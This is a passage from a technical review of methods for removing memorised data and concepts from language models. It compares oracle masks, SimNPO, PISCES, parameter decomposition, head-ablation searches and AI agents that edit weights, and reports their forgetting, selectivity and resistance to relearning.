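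The oracle edit led in forgetting except on phone numbers. Token accuracy on the numbers to be forgotten was 6.3% in the 1B model and 11.0% in the 7B model after the oracle edit, compared with 1.7% and 1.1% after SimNPO.

### Does the removed data come back?

Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the edited models on personal data about other people and asked for each forgotten item 200 times. They counted a profile as leaked if the correct answer appeared at least once. For email addresses, the models edited with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large part of the forget set. The SimNPO model leaked less, and the oracle leaked the least.

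The oracle's advantage over SimNPO disappeared for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. MemFlex, which usually leaked a lot, leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model. A method with a precision near 0.5 can therefore still strongly resist this attack. SimNPO and the oracle tended to leak the same people's data, so some items may be hard to remove by any method, although this overlap is based on few leaked profiles.

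The attack is also fairly mild. It reuses the fine-tuning procedure that taught the models to answer questions, which trains only small additions to the last two blocks. The storage masks don't cover those blocks, so the attack can expose information that earlier layers still produce but can't restore the edited weights. Fine-tuning all the weights would be a harder test of whether the data is gone.

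### Why did the true location help here but not in the earlier test?

Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make removal more robust, whereas Lee and colleagues found no benefit from training the true storage vectors instead of random ones. The two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Storage unit | Whole value vectors | Individual weights, including attention |
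| Share that the oracle may edit | 10% of value vectors | 15% of maskable weights |
| Where the model learned the retained content | In all weights | In separate masks |
| Forget and retain content | Same kind of question | Different kinds of personal data |
| Objective | Four losses on the forget set | Gradient Difference, with a retain term |
| Comparison for the oracle | Random mask with the same objective | Other methods with other objectives |
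| Outcome | Balance of forgetting and retention in the model's answers | Answers, general ability, precision and leakage |

The most important difference is that Boglioni and colleagues never run Gradient Difference on a random mask or on all the weights, either in the main text of the LACUNA study or in its appendices. The oracle's success could therefore come from the objective, from changing only 15% of the weights, or from the location of those weights.

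The settings also differed: in the 1B model, SimNPO's forget loss had 300 times the weight of its retain loss, compared with 5 times for the oracle. These ratios aren't directly comparable because the losses have different scales, but the methods differed in more than location. The two studies don't contradict each other, because only Lee and colleagues tested location on its own.

A matched comparison might still favour the true location in LACUNA, because the oracle mask excludes the weights that store information about the retained people. A random mask of the same size, drawn from all the maskable weights, would include about 15% of those weights. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the weights in the oracle mask also stored retained content, so choosing the true location didn't protect that content. Ordinary training doesn't store David Lewis's address and Mary Jones's address in separate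 weights either, so someone editing an ordinary model couldn't count on this advantage.

The choice of outcome could matter as well. Two edits can produce the same answers and differ only after further training, which Lee and colleagues didn't test. In the experiment with forest stories, the ranking of methods depended on whether loss was measured before or after further training. When all the forest stories were labelled, RMU produced the highest loss on them of any method, but training on just 64 such stories undid most of its effect. A model that had never seen the forest stories was the most resistant to this training. In a larger experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed biology by zeroing the weights they had routed it to. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to return to its baseline loss, compared with 13 million after RMU.

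*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) offers a reason why an edit's location might affect its resistance to attack. It distinguishes components that look up a fact from later ones that extract it for the answer. If an edit blocks only the extraction, the fact remains in the running state, where an attacker may find another way to read it. The paper therefore proposes editing the lookup components. This would favour some locations over others, but it doesn't imply that an edit must change the exact weights that learned the fact.

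The difference in units is a less likely explanation. A scattered mask includes weights from every large matrix, so training should also have many ways to cancel the effect of the storage weights when the mask is random. The difference in objectives is harder to judge, because a retain term might make it easier to find a selective edit with the oracle, but it might help just as much with a random mask.

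LACUNA's released models and masks would allow a direct test. An experimenter could run Gradient Difference on the true mask, on several random masks of the same size and on all the weights, with equal tuning for each, and then attack the resulting models by training them further. Some of the random masks should exclude the weights that store information about the retained people, to separate the benefit of editing the right weights from the benefit of leaving those weights unchanged.

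### Does forced storage resemble ordinary storage?

If training can change only a few weights, the model has to store the content in those weights, even if it would normally use others. LACUNA's masks of 1% and 2% were too small for either model to memorise the data to a usable degree. Even with a 5% mask, the models memorised less than when all the weights could change. This suggests that ordinary training spreads such data over more weights, although a model can also use more weights than it needs.

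Chang and colleagues and Boglioni and colleagues also chose the storage weights at random, whereas ordinary training makes the largest changes to the weights with the largest gradients. If those weights form patterns, such as a group of neurons that all respond to a person's name, a saliency score could find them more easily than it finds randomly chosen weights. A poor result on a model with forced storage may therefore underestimate how well a method works on an ordinarily trained model.

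Ordinary storage could also be harder to edit cleanly. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) found in a controlled experiment that memorised text resembling natural language becomes entangled with general language ability and is then difficult to remove. LACUNA reproduces some of this overlap because ordinary text can change the storage weights too. A classifier could barely distinguish the masked weights from the others (an F1 score of 0.485, against 0.438 for guessing). The masks are therefore hard to discover from the weights alone, but this doesn't show that the weights work together as they would after ordinary training.

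The best evidence that results carry over to naturally memorised text comes from the two benchmarks of Chang and colleagues. Learned masks did best and activation did worst, both at finding injected sentences and at erasing naturally memorised passages. This agreement concerns only the ranking of five methods on verbatim text, not how often they are right. It is also weak evidence about removal by fine-tuning, because the deletion test only zeroed neurons.

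For sensitive data, Boglioni and colleagues suggest confining memorisation to chosen weights from the start instead of searching for it later. Ghosal and colleagues do this with neurons that switch on only for a particular repeated passage. In a model with about a billion parameters, this isolated the memorised text while the model still generalised well. The method must be set up before training, so it can't be used to remove an address from an existing model.

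## Do other ways of locating weights do better?

A saliency score may pick poor targets because neurons and rows are the wrong units to score, or because it measures the wrong quantity. One neuron often takes part in many concepts, so some researchers use a different unit. Others keep ordinary units but measure the effect of changing them, instead of estimating it from activations or gradients.

### Removing features instead of neurons

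A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector from the model, such as the output of a feed-forward layer, as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ m_1 w_1 + m_2 w_2 + … + m_k w_k

Here x has d numbers, k is much larger than d, and w_f is the direction of feature f. Training pushes the autoencoder to rebuild x accurately while keeping most of the feature activations m_f at zero. Ideally, each feature then stands for one concept.

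Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, use these features to edit value vectors. A layer's output is a weighted sum of its value vectors, so an autoencoder trained on the outputs can also split up the vectors. Their method, PISCES, has three steps:

1. **Find the concept's features.** For every feature, compute how much its direction w_f raises or lowers the score of each token. Keep the features whose most affected tokens mostly concern the concept, then check the list by hand.
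2. **Find the value vectors that contain them.** Let m_f^i be the activation of feature f on value vector v_i, and M_f the largest such activation over all value vectors. Select v_i if m_f^i is at least τ × M_f.
3. **Edit.** In each selected vector, replace m_f^i with −μ × M_f and rebuild the vector.

Apart from reconstruction error, the edit moves v_i along w_f by −(m_f^i + μ M_f) and leaves its other features unchanged. None of the three steps scores activations or gradients on text that contains the concept. PISCES changes both the score and the unit, so we can't tell from its results which one was at fault.

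Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, baseball and uranium, and asked 50 open questions about each. They tried 100 settings per method. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the unedited model's. "Relearned" is accuracy on the removed concept after further training on text that discusses the concept but doesn't contain the answers. ELM, the only new method here, trains a small addition to the weights.

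| Method | Gemma-2-2B, concept | Similar topics | Relearned | Llama-3.1-8B, concept | Similar topics | Relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 52.1 | 24.5 | 58.7 | 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 79.5 | 73.6 | 77.2 | 102.3 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 85.4 | 21.2 | 71.1 | 103.1 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 8.3 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 51.5 | 7.7 | 87.6 | 65.4 |

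In Llama, PISCES and RMU are equally accurate and selective within the margin of error, so PISCES's only clear advantage is that the model relearns less of the erased knowledge. In Gemma, PISCES is also more selective than the other methods. MEMIT resists relearning just as well there, but it cut the model's MMLU score to 57% of the original, while PISCES kept 97%. MEMIT's resistance may therefore reflect the damage, since a badly damaged model may be slow to learn anything.

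PISCES depends on the autoencoder having a suitable feature. Across the eleven concepts in Gemma, the better the chosen features matched the concept, the less knowledge of it remained in the edited model (a correlation of −0.72). PISCES did well on golf and baseball and worse on uranium, for which the autoencoder had no precise feature. MMLU accuracy also tended to fall more for concepts with more selected features, probably because the autoencoder's reconstruction errors add up.

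Features found for whole layers may not be the best way to split a single neuron. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) look for directions close to a neuron's own weight vector that strongly affect a few tokens and barely affect the rest. The search needs no text and no runs of the model. To check a direction, they had a language model describe it and write texts that fit the description. For 71% of directions in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, those texts activated the neuron more than neutral texts did. The rate was at most 49% for autoencoder features and 25% by chance. Removing one direction from a neuron suppressed that direction's tokens by about 90% in text decoded from the neuron's weights, and did not suppress the tokens of its other directions. They did not test whether such edits remove knowledge from the model.

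### Splitting the weight matrices

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

W ≈ U_1 V_1ᵀ + U_2 V_2ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ

Given an input x, component c computes the number V_c · x and outputs that number times the vector U_c. The value vectors of a feed-forward layer already form a sum of such components, one per neuron, each using only that neuron's activation. Parameter decomposition also allows components that use a combination of many neurons' activations.

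A matrix can be decomposed in infinitely many ways, so the method, called VPD, trains for a decomposition with four properties. The components must add up to the original weights. Each component must be as simple as possible, and each input should need as few components as possible. Removing the components an input doesn't need, fully or partly and in any combination, must leave the output unchanged. A second network learns to predict which components each input needs. To enforce the fourth property, training searches for the removals that change the output most and adjusts the components until even those removals change it little.

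If either of two components is enough to produce David Lewis's address, training has to mark at least one as needed, because removing both changes the output. But it doesn't have to mark both, and if an editor deletes only the marked one, the other can still produce the address.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. To reach larger models, Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed only what the model uses on chosen text and left the rest of each matrix in one block (*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, 2026). They applied this targeted version, tPD, to a 12-layer model that completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Removing the components specific to these prompts stopped both completions and barely changed predictions on other text. When they swapped the output directions of two matching components,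 the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd". They tried this on only two pairs, and it worked on both.

This result depended on including ordinary text in the training data. When Vigouroux and Sharkey trained the decomposition on the two prompts alone, the components still reproduced the completions, but removing them badly damaged the model's performance on other text. The two prompts constrain a component only along the directions that their activations cover. Vigouroux and Sharkey also note that short, fixed completions are relatively easy to remove.

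### How far does an edit stay on target?

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) ties each component to one feature of the running state. Its method, ASPD, learns the features and components together, and component c is active only when feature c is. The components must also reproduce the matrix's output, ŷ ≈ Wx, which gives training a more direct signal than the model's final prediction does.

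To test edits, Cao and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the output of the matrix and picked one of its features as the target. They used attribution patching to find the components with the largest effect on that feature, deleted between 1 and 50 of them from the weights, and ran the model on a million tokens. They then calculated

localisation = change in target features / change in other features

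ratio = localisation of this edit / localisation of an edit to equally many random components

A ratio above 1 means the chosen components keep the change more on target than random ones do. The table covers a single target feature and one matrix per model.

| Model | ASPD, localisation | ASPD, ratio | VPD, localisation | VPD, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.040 | 3.1 | 0.017 | 0.9 |
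| Gemma-2-2B | 0.013 | 2.7 | 0.004 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.053 | 6.7 | 0.020 | 0.9 |

With several target features at once, the ratio in Qwen3-8B was 11.1 for ASPD and 0.8 for VPD. Both methods used the same score, so the better result comes from the components. This is some evidence that the choice of unit matters, though the experiment didn't include edits to plain neurons, the natural comparison.

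The ratios also exaggerate the difference. In Qwen3-8B, ASPD's ratio is more than seven times VPD's, but its localisation is only 2.7 times as high. The gap between the ratios is larger because random edits were less localised with ASPD's components than with VPD's (about 0.008 against 0.022, as implied by the ratios). Even the best localisation, 0.053, means that the target feature changed about a twentieth as much as the other features did. That may be far more than one feature's share, but most of the change was in other features. The test also measures features inside the model, not what the model knows or writes.

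### Tests against untargeted edits

*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, November 2026) tested these methods on removing knowledge. VPD failed even on the facts used to tune it. Proud and Fram changed its training to favour components whose deletion removes a fact without other damage, and tried six settings on each of 34 facts in the 67-million-parameter model. Weak edits left the facts in place, and stronger ones damaged neighbouring facts or the model's performance on general text. The method sometimes selected the same components for different facts.

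The targeted version did better, but it damaged neighbouring facts before it had removed the targeted ones. Proud and Fram located components for facts about film directors in Qwen3-1.7B and deleted them. When accuracy on neighbouring film facts began to drop, accuracy on the director facts had fallen by 0.20 to 0.24 from 0.90, so the model still answered at least 66% of those questions correctly. Deleting the located components was more selective than deleting random ones, clearly in one of two decompositions and slightly in the other.

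RMU, which doesn't locate anything first, removed about 0.70. This comparison favours RMU, because Proud and Fram didn't check the damage to neighbouring facts at that point. The targeted decomposition also covered only the feed-forward blocks in layers 18 to 27, so the facts may have partly survived in the rest of the model.

A later experiment added a control missing from the original PISCES study by applying the same edit to random features. It used PISCES to remove knowledge of Harry Potter and the Republic of Ireland from Gemma-2-2B. The edited models resisted relearning better than matched RMU models, but so did several models with random features edited, even though those edits had initially removed less knowledge. The resistance could therefore come from the way PISCES rewrites value vectors rather than from the features it picks. The random controls were incomplete and only partly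 matched for damage, so the source of the resistance is still uncertain.

A fourth method avoids searching for weights by resetting the input vectors of tokens that each name one entity. In a retrained copy of the small model, this lowered recall of the targeted facts to 0.06. But the method needs a separate token for each entity, and only 1 of the 307 tokens that Proud and Fram checked in Qwen3 qualified.

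### Many random ablations at once

Instead of ablating units one at a time, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, zero attention heads in random groups. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. For each group, they measure the model's accuracy y on 100 problems and assume that the effects of the heads add up:

y = baseline + sum of x_j over the zeroed heads + noise

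One hundred groups give 100 equations for 1,024 unknown effects x_j, which is normally too few to determine them. The method therefore fits the effects to the measurements while keeping the sum of their absolute values small. This sets most effects to zero and can recover the right heads if only a few matter. The heads with the most negative effects are then selected for ablation.

The table shows the effect of zeroing the five heads that each search found for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Changes are in percentage points, and the last column averages four tests of general ability.

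| Search | Evaluations | GSM8K | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every head, keep the worst loss, repeat five times | 5,120 | −55.4 | −1.3 |
| Test every head once | 1,024 | −47.9 | −2.4 |
| Random groups | 200 | −39.5 | −1.9 |
| Random groups, each head zeroed about equally often | 100 | −48.4 | −1.1 |

The last row was a good run, since the average over three runs was −40.6. Zeroing the heads also lowered accuracy on a separate arithmetic test by 60.2 points, so they matter beyond the problems used to select them. Two heads account for most of the effect on GSM8K, and an earlier study of arithmetic in the same model had identified both.

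The rest of the list is less reliable. With 100 evaluations, the method found on average only a third of the five heads that matter most when tested singly, and with 300 it found about half. Bair and colleagues compare it mainly with other searches rather than with zeroing five random heads. They also had to remove "universal" heads from the results by hand. Zeroing one such head in layer 1 lowered accuracy by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on general ability, so testing only the target task wouldn't show that the head also affects other tasks.

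Ablating groups of heads gives some credit to backup heads. Suppose either of two heads is enough for the task, and each group contains any given head with probability p. Zeroing the first head then matters only when the second is also in the group, so the first head's estimated effect is p times the full drop in performance, whereas ablating it alone would give an estimate of zero.

The method works best for broad abilities. Bair and colleagues found no small set of heads in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal greatly reduced hazardous knowledge. They found such heads in two smaller models, but zeroing them lowered MMLU scores just as much, so the heads probably help with multiple-choice questions in general.

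Measuring also takes far more computation than a gradient score. A forward and backward pass takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass alone. On the same 100 problems, 100 ablation runs take about 33 times as much as one gradient pass, and testing every head once takes about 340 times as much. The gradient pass scores every weight in the model, while the ablations score only 1,024 heads. If k of the N units matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly as k log(N/k). This is about 27 for 5 of 1,024 heads, but about 63,000 for 1% of the 1.4 million rows in Llama-3.1-8B.

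### AI agents that edit weights

A language model can also search for the weights to edit. In early November 2026, Takehi and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra inspect and edit the weights of the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights and raised the small model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%, mainly by stopping it from getting stuck in loops. Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalpel and Brush* that the study did not compare these edits with random edits of the same size.

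Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, ran 16 such searches on two models. In each search, the agent could run the target model 50 times but could not use gradients, and it tested its edits on separate development questions. Its best mathematics edit raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 8.35% to 37.80% by changing 1,023 weights, nearly the whole value vector of one neuron in layer 23. Two repeats changed between one and two million weights in the same matrix and gained 5.0 and 27.3 points.

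The agent can't reliably predict which edits will work. In six of the 16 searches, it kept the original weights. In the larger model, one mathematics edit gained 29.7 points on the development questions but lost 0.35 on the held-out ones. The successful edits also affect tasks other than the one they target. The 1,023-weight edit raised accuracy by 12 points on instruction following and 20 on science problems, so it probably repaired a general fault instead of changing anything specific to mathematics.

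Koltcov and colleagues added the missing controls. They gave a DeepSeek agent up to 50 evaluations to improve how a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model solves differential equations. They measured this with BLEU, which compares the wording of an answer with that of a reference answer.

| Edit | Weights changed | BLEU | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.461 | 88% |
| Agent, 64 value vectors in layers 15 and 19 | 98,304 | 0.590 | 80% |
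| Agent, vectors of two tokens | 3,072 | 0.571 | 84% |
| Agent, 85 value vectors in layer 27 | 130,335 | 0.551 | 84% |
| Random value vectors in layers 15 and 19 | 98,304 | 0.463–0.468 | 82–86% |
| First edit's value vectors, random direction | 98,304 | 0.457 | 90% |

The controls show that the size of the edit can't explain the gain, but not that the agent found special weights, because edits in three different places worked and changing the same value vectors in a random direction did nothing. In the first run, the agent picked the value vectors with the largest gradients and then trained them, so it was using a saliency score itself. The agent taught the model to write formulas in the reference style, for example with braces around subscripts, but the share of correct solutions did not rise.

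On a second task, classifying emotions in short comments, the edits did improve the answers. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.10 to between 0.40 and 0.45. But when Koltcov and colleagues wrote an ordinary linear classifier into the weight rows the agent had chosen, they got 0.42. The agent therefore found a place and a form for the edit, but the study did not test whether a simpler search would have found equally good ones.

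*WeightBench* (2026), which tests how well language models edit weights, finds that they still can't patch a fault precisely without damaging other behaviour. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an agent may find an edit by trial and error without understanding the weights. The search also takes a lot of computation. In Hu and colleagues' searches, each of the 50 requests can cover many prompts, and the agent, which is much larger than the model it edits, also runs up to 300 analyses of its own.
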